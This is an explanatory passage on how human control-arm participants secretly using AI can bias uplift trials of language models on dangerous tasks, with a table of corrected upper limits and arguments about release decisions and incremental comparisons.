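Suppose a developer would add stronger safeguards if a model raised novices' scores on a dangerous task by at least 15 points. The true uplift is 18 points, but a fifth of the controls secretly use a similar model. The trial measures 14.4 points on average, so the developer releases the model without the stronger safeguards.

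A larger trial with a contaminated control arm would estimate the diluted effect more precisely, but it would not correct the dilution. Its confidence interval might run from 12 to 17 points when the true effect is 18. Extra participants do help researchers detect that some uplift exists. But a very large trial could mislead readers about the size of the uplift more than a small one, because they would have more confidence in the wrong figure.

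Claims about the largest plausible effect need particular care. Hong and colleagues conclude from the upper end of the interval around their pooled estimate that LLM access is unlikely to multiply success on a typical laboratory task by more than about 2.6. The table below shows how that limit of 2.62 would change if some controls had received the full benefit of AI.

| Controls receiving the full benefit of AI | Corrected upper limit |
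|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6 times |
| 5% | 2.9 times |
| 10% | 3.2 times |
| 20% | 4.4 times |

About 5% admitted using AI, and only occasionally, so the published limit may need little correction. Still, the table shows why a claim that AI cannot help much depends on how well the control arm followed the rules. Studies that make such claims could report the upper limit for several plausible cheating rates, as the table does.

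If a study wrongly finds a large uplift, a developer might needlessly delay a useful model or restrict legitimate biologists. But it can lift those restrictions when better evidence arrives. If a study misses a real uplift and the developer releases the model's weights, it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. Missing a real uplift is usually the worse mistake when the possible harm is severe and hard to reverse.

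One objection is that controls who use older chatbots may be the more realistic comparison. Anyone planning to misuse a new model can probably use existing ones already, so a release decision should perhaps depend on how much the new model adds to them.

This is a reasonable argument for deliberately giving the control arm an older model, as METR did when it compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6. Secret use is a poor substitute because researchers don't know which models the controls used or how often. Some may even have used the new model. The study would then compare full access with an unknown mixture of no AI, old AI and new AI, so it couldn't properly measure the new model's effect relative to either no AI or an older model.

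Measuring only what each new model adds over the previous one can also hide a large total effect. If six successive models each raise novices' scores by 4 points, every study finds a small effect, but novices using the last model score 24 points higher than they would have without AI. To detect the total effect, at least some studies need a control group that actually works without AI.
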